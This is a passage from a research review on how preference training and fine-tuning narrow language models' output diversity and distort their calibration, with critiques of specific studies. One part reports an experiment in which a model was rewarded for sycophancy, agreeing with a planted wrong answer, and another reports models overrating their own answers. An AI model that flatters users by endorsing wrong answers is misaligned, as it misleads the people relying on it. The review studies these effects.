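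The gain from voting depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines the gain, but this can't be the direct cause, because two correct solutions with different wording count as votes for the same number. If a model is right 60% of the time on every problem and scatters its wrong answers, voting will bring it close to 100%. Voting leaves a second model at 60% if it always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 60% of the problems. A model with varied solutions is probably more like the first, which would explain why variety among correct answers and the gain from voting go together.

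Voting can also reinforce an error. The questions in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions, so the most frequent answer is often wrong, and voting lowered every model's accuracy on the benchmark, including the base model's.

### Reasoning and chat templates

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether some of the narrowing comes from the format in which a model answers, in which case users could undo it with a different prompt. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and report that variety didn't recover. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights.

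The paper's own figures for summaries don't fit this conclusion. Switching off the reasoning raised the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became worse. On CNN/DailyMail, they beat the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning but only 50% without it, so some of the extra variety was probably bad writing. For stories and contested topics, switching off the reasoning changed little.

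Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, attribute the loss of variety to a different part of the format, the chat template. This is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They found that chat templates significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in instruction-tuned models' answers. They compared the templates with only one simpler prompt style, so other styles might give different results.

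The two findings are compatible, because skipping the reasoning leaves the rest of the chat format in place. A template has no effect of its own on a model that has never seen it in training. It may act as a cue for the behaviour that the model learned alongside it, so that removing it brings back some of the base model's variety. The loss of variety would then be in the weights but still depend on the prompt. This also complicates comparisons between a base model and its chat version, which often differ in both weights and template.

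### When a model can no longer take the other side

A model that usually gives one view could still serve everyone if it gave other views on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training preserves this ability. They distinguish *default collapse*, in which a model favours one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from *steerability loss*, in which it also stops following instructions to take another.

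Their main experiments use questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two options at opposite ends of a cultural value, for instance individual choice against loyalty to a group. For each of six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which gives twelve runs per setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, two areas they had kept out of training.

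The default score is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the trained side's option. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the requested option under both instructions, one for each side. In the recognition test, the model is given a description of one side and has to pick the option that expresses it, and again it has to be right for both sides. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The last row is for the one-sided model after further training on recognition questions alone.

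| Llama 3.1 | Default on trained side | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

One-sided SFT nearly eliminated steerability, and the effect was just as strong for work and family. DPO also produced an almost complete default collapse at every strength of the KL penalty, but more than 80% of questions remained steerable at $\beta=2$, compared with fewer than 25% at $\beta=0.05$. A model with a strong default can therefore still take the other side, but harder optimisation makes this less likely. Since SFT also caused both default collapse and the loss of steerability, neither effect requires a reward score.

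Dierking and colleagues use the recognition test to check whether the models are unable to follow the instruction or refuse to. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so they conclude that the models mainly lose the ability to tell which option matches the requested view, and that refusal accounts for only a small share of the failures.

A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to pick the trained side's option whatever the question. Such a model would be right for one side and wrong for the other, so it would always fail the recognition test. Random guessing would pass about 25% of the time, so a pass rate of 11% suggests a habit more than a loss of knowledge. The quick recovery also fits this explanation, although the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have carried over to the other.

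Free-form answers also suggest that much of the knowledge survives. The researchers removed the options and had another model rate each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When they asked Llama 3.1 for the untrained side, its score fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 afterwards. On average it still argued for that side, though less strongly, even though it almost never picked that side's option in multiple choice. Its answers to neutral prompts moved from 4.00 to 6.09 towards the trained side, so the default also changed outside multiple choice.

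In a smaller experiment, the researchers used Pew Research Center opinion surveys to train Llama 3.1 towards the majority view of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell only from 46% to 31%, partly because it was low to begin with. Further training on recognition questions raised it to 66%.

These experiments deliberately push a model in one direction, whereas developers usually train for many goals at once. The researchers ran each combination of settings only once, so the effect of chance on the results is unknown. They also propose stance-distribution matching, an objective that sets how often each view should appear.

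### What happens when some labels favour the other side

In most of these runs, every label favoured the same side. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models after flipping the labels on 25% or 45% of the questions. The table shows how often the resulting policies favoured the majority's side. The paper's $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so its values of 5 and 1,000 appear as 0.2 and 0.001.

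| Labels | Default at $\beta=0.2$ | Default at $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| All on one side | 52% | 92% |
| 25% flipped | 58% | 93% |
| 45% flipped | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a 75–25 split had the same effect as unanimous labels. The default score counts only which option is more probable, so a policy that gave the majority's option 75% of the time on every question would score 100%. The result therefore shows that the majority's option was more probable on nearly every question, but it does not establish the predicted amplification of the majority or show that the minority's answers disappeared.

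The researchers created disagreement by flipping the labels on some questions. Each question had only one label, so the flipped labels represent minority opinions on different questions rather than a divided vote on each one. The reward models learned a general preference for the majority's side and applied it even to most of the questions whose labels they had seen flipped, so they had not simply memorised the labels.

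The reward models scored the two options closer together when the labels showed a weaker preference. In the runs that favoured accepting authority over questioning it, the median gap fell from 0.42 with unanimous labels to 0.23 with a quarter of the labels flipped and 0.01 with 45% flipped. At $\beta=0.001$, however, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the higher-scoring option by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so only the direction of the gap matters.

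This also explains the 70% in the last row. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward models scored the majority's option higher on only about two thirds of the new questions, and the policies favoured the majority's side about as often.

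## Comparisons of released models, and of what people write with them

Most people only use finished models. Researchers can compare answers sampled from these models, but they can easily attribute a difference to the wrong cause, as happened in 2022.

### A model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Text-davinci-002 kept replying to "Are bugs real?" that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 hardly changed text-davinci-002's answers, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

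In the post's original title and text, janus blamed RLHF. Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. By the time janus learned this, they had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the explanation. Commenters on a later post also pointed out that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so davinci had been the wrong comparison.

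The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause, but not human preferences. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on answers that people rated highly, the ratings still determine which answers the model imitates. The case is therefore consistent with the evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can narrow a model's answers.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated some of the tests and added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The post measured the entropy of each model's next token, which for these prompts was the number. The RLHF model didn't settle on 97, and the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than that of the tuned models across four prompts.

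This is a good reason not to generalise from one model's favourite number. However, next-token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's stories or poems are. A commenter recalled a GPT model that its developers had trained too hard to write positive text, so that every story ended in a wedding party. Token entropy might not reveal that kind of repetition. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's.

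### Similarity within and between models

Later studies sampled whole answers from many more models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers from each model per request. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

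Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, though both come from one company. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

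A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but that baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling rule meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

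Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% compared it to a river and only 3.3% to anything related to weaving. The critique thus replaces two groups of answers with one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which does not make the models look more varied. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

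Their 15 models included some from the 2025–26 generation, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the earlier study, so by this measure the problem persisted in newer models. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) likewise reports that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid.

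Neither side of the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Eight people and ten samples

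For *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), eight of the researchers each answered the same 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 requests. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, they gave seven different names, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five answers.

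The benchmark counts two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Renaming the hero of a story doesn't make it a distinct answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them, whose accuracy the paper gives as 79% in one place and 71% in another. They sampled ten answers per request from 20 models. The utility score in the table combines variety with quality as judged by a reward model. Repeats score zero, and later answers count for less.

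| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family tended to give fewer distinct answers. The low utility of Llama 3.2 1B suggests that some of the small models' variety comes from bad answers. But Gemma 2 2B scored higher than the 27B version on both distinct answers and utility, so bad answers can't explain the whole difference.

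The human comparison is between eight people and one model that answers eight times. Zhang and colleagues note that a single person would probably recommend the same car every time, and that consistency may be what a user wants. It becomes a problem when many people ask the same model and all get the same recommendation.

The models could produce more variety when the prompt required it. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight people. A general instruction to give novel answers had little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request for a metaphor. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

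### Tuned models against their base models

Comparing finished models can't show what post-training changed. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, kept the base model fixed. They tested the Llama 3.1 base model at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Meta's Instruct version, and three versions made with the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

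Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. All the tuned models answered 7 most often, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, but 7 was its most common answer too, so post-training probably strengthened an existing bias.

When writing ten numbers in a row, the tuned models usually repeated none. A random sequence of ten numbers from this range averages about three repeats, and the base model came close to that. The tuned models' sequences could therefore look evenly spread and still be predictable.

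The models also played two games against a program that could read their move probabilities and choose the best reply. In rock paper scissors, a model that always plays rock loses every round. In hide and seek, the model picks a hiding place and the program searches one place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
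|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO each made the model easier to predict. In hide and seek, the model lost 45 points after SFT and another 36 after DPO. In rock paper scissors, the loss from DPO was about twice the loss from SFT. Preference training therefore accounts for a larger share of the loss in these games than on the open-ended tasks in the Olmo study, where SFT caused most of it.

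Scoring each answer separately is poorly suited to requests such as those for a random number. The answers 4 and 7 are equally good, and a model's performance depends on how often it gives each, which a score for a single answer can't reward. But preference data probably contain few requests for random numbers, so the models may have learned to favor certain answers from other kinds of request.

West and Potts also held small poetry contests between the 70B base model and two tuned versions. Each of four topics had five four-line poems from each model, and people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original and a tuned model wrote the one judged most pleasant. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

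If raters' choices generally follow pleasantness, a reward model trained on them will favour pleasant poems. However, this experiment is small and covers only the winning poems. A model with very uneven output has a better chance of writing the most original poem, even if most of its poems are poor. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 in overall preference.

### Simulated people

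Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants, which requires the simulated people to differ from one another. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Each pair had one model with preference training and one without. They simulated different people by raising the temperature or by changing the text before the question, for example to describe a person's age, job and home town.

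In one task, people and models named the colour that goes best with a word, twice for each of 199 words. If people hold different views, two answers from the same person should be closer together than answers from different people. The measure of this gap was 15.82 for humans, and no model came near it. Preference training lowered the models' values by about 0.5 on average. The other task was to choose which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of a word was 0.43 for humans judging animals and 0.69 for humans judging politicians. Preference training lowered this probability by 0.08 in the models.

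Both effects were statistically significant, but the effect on colours was small compared with the human score. The Gemma pair was an exception under some conditions. Four of the five preference-trained models learned from AI judgements. The fifth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human judgements, but its base model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both analyses. The study therefore does not directly compare a model before and after training on human judgements.

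In the similarity task, two simulated people disagreed about as often as two humans would, or more often. But they rarely split into consistent groups, such as people who thought of a politician one way and people who thought of that politician another way. Random noise can make a model's answers vary even when they all reflect a single point of view.

### How many different claims a model makes

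Other studies count the claims in models' answers, which reflect viewpoint more closely than wording does. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics in 200 different ways. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure, like the Vendi score, is an effective number, in this case of different claims.

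Among the models, GPT-5 had the highest score, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, and the method probably understates the score for search. Newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen. Giving models access to search results raised their scores by about 660 on average, from about 940.

This improvement over time is compatible with the unchanged similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found, because Wright and colleagues changed the question 200 times, while Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the same one. A model can state more facts than its predecessor and still give the same metaphor to every user who asks for one. Invented facts also raise the score, because it is calculated without checking whether claims are true. That may be one reason smaller models scored higher than larger ones, although Wright and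 colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more.

They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. All the questions were in English. The models' answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones for five of eight countries, and they did not reflect the local articles significantly more for any country. The amount of English in the pretraining data could explain this result even if preference training had no effect.

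### Why models from different companies agree

Preference training could make each company's models repetitive without making them similar to other companies' models. For example, one company's model might always compare time to a river and another's to a thief. If models from different companies give similar responses, there must be a common cause, and preference training is only one possibility.

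Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from the same data, or from text that other companies' models wrote, but they couldn't test either explanation because the companies keep their training details secret. If SFT examples come from one popular model, the phrases it uses most can spread to many others.

Reward models could also push different companies' models in the same direction. To see how reward models treat answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and another 25 judge each of 500 pairs, then compared these judgements with the scores from six reward models. The scores agreed less with people's average judgements when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

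Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the answers. When all the answers in a group have similar human ratings, there is little difference to predict, so the correlation falls even for a good reward model. The average of 25 ratings is also less precise where people disagree strongly. The result still matters for training, because a small $\beta$ amplifies any gap between the scores of equally good answers. Raters' preference for familiar text could make several companies' reward models favour the same answer.

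Released models also differ in their system prompts, sampling settings and how much they reason before answering. Ranking companies by the variety of their models' outputs therefore can't isolate the effect of their preference training.

### Essays written with a model

Repetitive models could also make people's own writing more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several studies that raise this concern, including Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), who report that language models homogenise people's ideas, and Doshi and Hauser (2024), who report that AI makes individual work more creative but a group's work less varied. However, an experiment that only compares people with and without an assistant can't show whether preference training is responsible.

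In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote argumentative essays with the base model GPT-3, with InstructGPT, or without help. Essays by different people were more alike when they used InstructGPT, and both wording and content were less varied. GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect, so suggestions from a language model don't always make essays more alike.

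The difference came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so there was no sign that the model had narrowed the writers' own ideas, at least while they were writing these essays. InstructGPT was trained with both SFT and RLHF, and the experiment can't show which of the two made its suggestions so similar.

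## Evidence on calibration: whether confidence still matches accuracy

If preference training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, it may also make the model too sure of them. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Many papers report that RLHF damages calibration, but few compare the same model before and after training on human preferences alone.

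### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. It gets four of the first group right and two of the second, so its accuracy is 80% and 40%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, and the ECE is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.20=0.15$. The table shows how the ECE would change if the model gave the same ten answers with different confidence levels.

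| Confidence in the two groups of five | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 100% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A constant confidence of 60% has a perfect ECE because six of the ten answers are right, but it doesn't show which six. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It is lowest when the confidence is both accurate and informative.

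ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model that always reports 100% confidence improves from six right answers out of ten to eight, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20 although its confidence has not changed. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Studies define their bins differently, so their values are comparable only within a study.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can read the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. They can also sample several answers and measure confidence as the share that agree. A model can be well calibrated by one of these methods and badly calibrated by another. Most users see only what the model writes.

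### The observations from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models but also briefly tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed this. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Between two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86% and one of 90% becomes 71%. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

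OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also found that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

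Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B were generally worse calibrated in the chat version than in the base version. They then tested whether the stated confidence of several commercial chat models was better calibrated than token probabilities. The table gives the ECE of GPT-4's answers to trivia questions, school science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

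| GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence did better on all three tests, and much better still on two of them when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the commercial models, so the researchers estimated them from agreement among samples. The result is often summarised as stated confidence beating token probabilities, but for those models the comparison was with these estimates.

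The advantage also varied by model. When the model gave one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its agreement score on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216). Llama 2 Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three tests, but on TriviaQA and SciQ it was less useful for identifying the answers most likely to be right.

### Base models and their tuned versions

A larger comparison appeared in June 2026. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used the token probabilities of the four options. These are averages over the six models:

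| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 73% | 0.22 |

Calibration worsened in all six models even though accuracy improved. The size of the change varied widely: calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Most of the increase remained without the chat template, so the template is not the main cause.

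This is strong evidence about post-training as a whole, but not about preference training. The researchers cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version trained with SFT and another trained with both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, which suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration. However, the preference labels for the DPO version, Zephyr, came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

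Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also looked at how the source of an answer affects a model's confidence in it. They showed each model a question and an answer, with the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by an average of 16 points when read from the probability of "true", 18 when stated as a percentage and 27 when stated in words. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

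This bias is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. The researchers didn't test whether preference training causes the bias. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

The tuned models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these tests. When they gave percentages for answers in their own turn, their ECE averaged 0.61, compared with 0.22 from token probabilities. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the models in that study rated their own best guess, while these had to rate all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that tends to endorse whatever answer is in front of it does much worse when it has to rate all four.

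### Three training methods with the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples. The examples came from the training sets of the seven benchmarks they used for testing. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

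| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable, but in their averages only DPO's AUROC got worse. GRPO's AUROC hardly changed, and ECE fell under both methods. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but the experiment still didn't reproduce the expected damage. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have occurred before the experiment began.

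The experiment doesn't involve human preferences either. GRPO rewarded the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while DPO trained it to prefer a correct answer to a wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, to an empty answer. SFT had an advantage because its data included answers labelled correct or incorrect in the same format as the test, which teaches a model how often "Yes" is the right response.

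Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one dataset may not improve calibration on another. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on correct answers to TriviaQA and tested it on MMLU. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU was 0.097 before training and 0.099 after.

### Rewards for correct answers and for agreement

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B through RL on mathematics problems, using verifiable rewards rather than human preferences. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 88% to more than 98% during training.

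Overall results on five mathematics tests depend on the measure. To isolate overconfidence, the researchers also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
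| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

For token probabilities, the ECE fell while the PCE rose. The reported PCE exceeds the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's printed formula. Dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins, instead of by the number of all answers, would explain this. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident even though the average error over all answers fell.

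Both errors fell for stated confidence, which doesn't fit the paper's general claim that this kind of training worsens overconfidence. AUROC changed more consistently. It fell for both kinds of confidence, so after training it was harder to use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sahoo tested a reward for sycophancy. Qwen3-8B earned 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and could earn up to 0.5 more for using confident language. After 750 training steps, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before. The difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.38$), so despite its title, the paper didn't find a collapse of calibration. The reward also deliberately exaggerates the bias of real raters, who sometimes favour agreement but don't consistently reward wrong answers. Before training, the model corrected the planted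 error in two of three sampled prompts, so stronger training pressure might have had a larger effect.

### Training with a learned reward model

Two other studies are closer to ordinary RLHF because they used PPO with a reward model learned from preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared SFT models with versions that had also gone through PPO, and asked both for a confidence score. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the SFT model's scores varied, while the PPO model's were nearly all at the top of the scale. The paper says that PPO made calibration worse, but its results for Llama 3 8B are mixed:

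| Llama 3 8B, answering directly | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 |
| SciQ | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 |
| GSM8K | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests, and on five of the six when the model reasoned before answering. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, this gives an average confidence of about 92.6% before PPO and 93.7% after it, so confidence seems to have risen, but by less than accuracy did.

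van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used PPO with a published reward model called URM. The ECE of Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K rose from 0.43 to 0.51. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 47%, however, which could account for most of the increase.

After PPO, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed at about 98%, while its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.13. Overconfidence can add at most 0.02 to the ECE of a model that is right 98% of the time, so nearly all of this error must be underconfidence. PPO therefore worsened calibration here by making the model more underconfident, whereas critics of RLHF describe overconfidence.

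### Does the objective sharpen every distribution?

One explanation of overconfidence is that the training objective pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, because when $\beta$ is small the optimal policy turns modest differences in reward into near certainty. SFT doesn't do this when its examples are representative, because it reproduces the frequencies in them.

Xie and colleagues' detailed results fit this explanation. They divided each benchmark's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, the four least confident groups on TriviaQA all averaged 0.000 confidence, although 14% to 30% of their answers were right. The four most confident groups averaged 1.000 and were right 79% to 96% of the time. The probabilities had moved too far toward both 0 and 1. After SFT, confidence on the same test rose gradually from 12% in the lowest group to 94% in the highest.

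In the test by Kadavath and colleagues, adjusting a single temperature largely restored the RLHF model's calibration. This is also consistent with uniform sharpening, which a temperature can undo. But Tian and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to GPT-4's sample agreement reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334. The small improvement may be partly due to how confidence was estimated. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it.

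Sharpening can be appropriate, since a model that has learned to solve a problem should be confident in its answer. It becomes harmful when the model is equally confident in wrong answers to new problems. Ma and colleagues argue that this overconfidence follows from their proof that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct solution. The proof's conclusion is too strong, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward.

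Sharpening also explains little about stated confidence. When a model writes "90% sure", the number is part of the text, and making that text more probable doesn't change the number.

### Do reward models favour confident wording?

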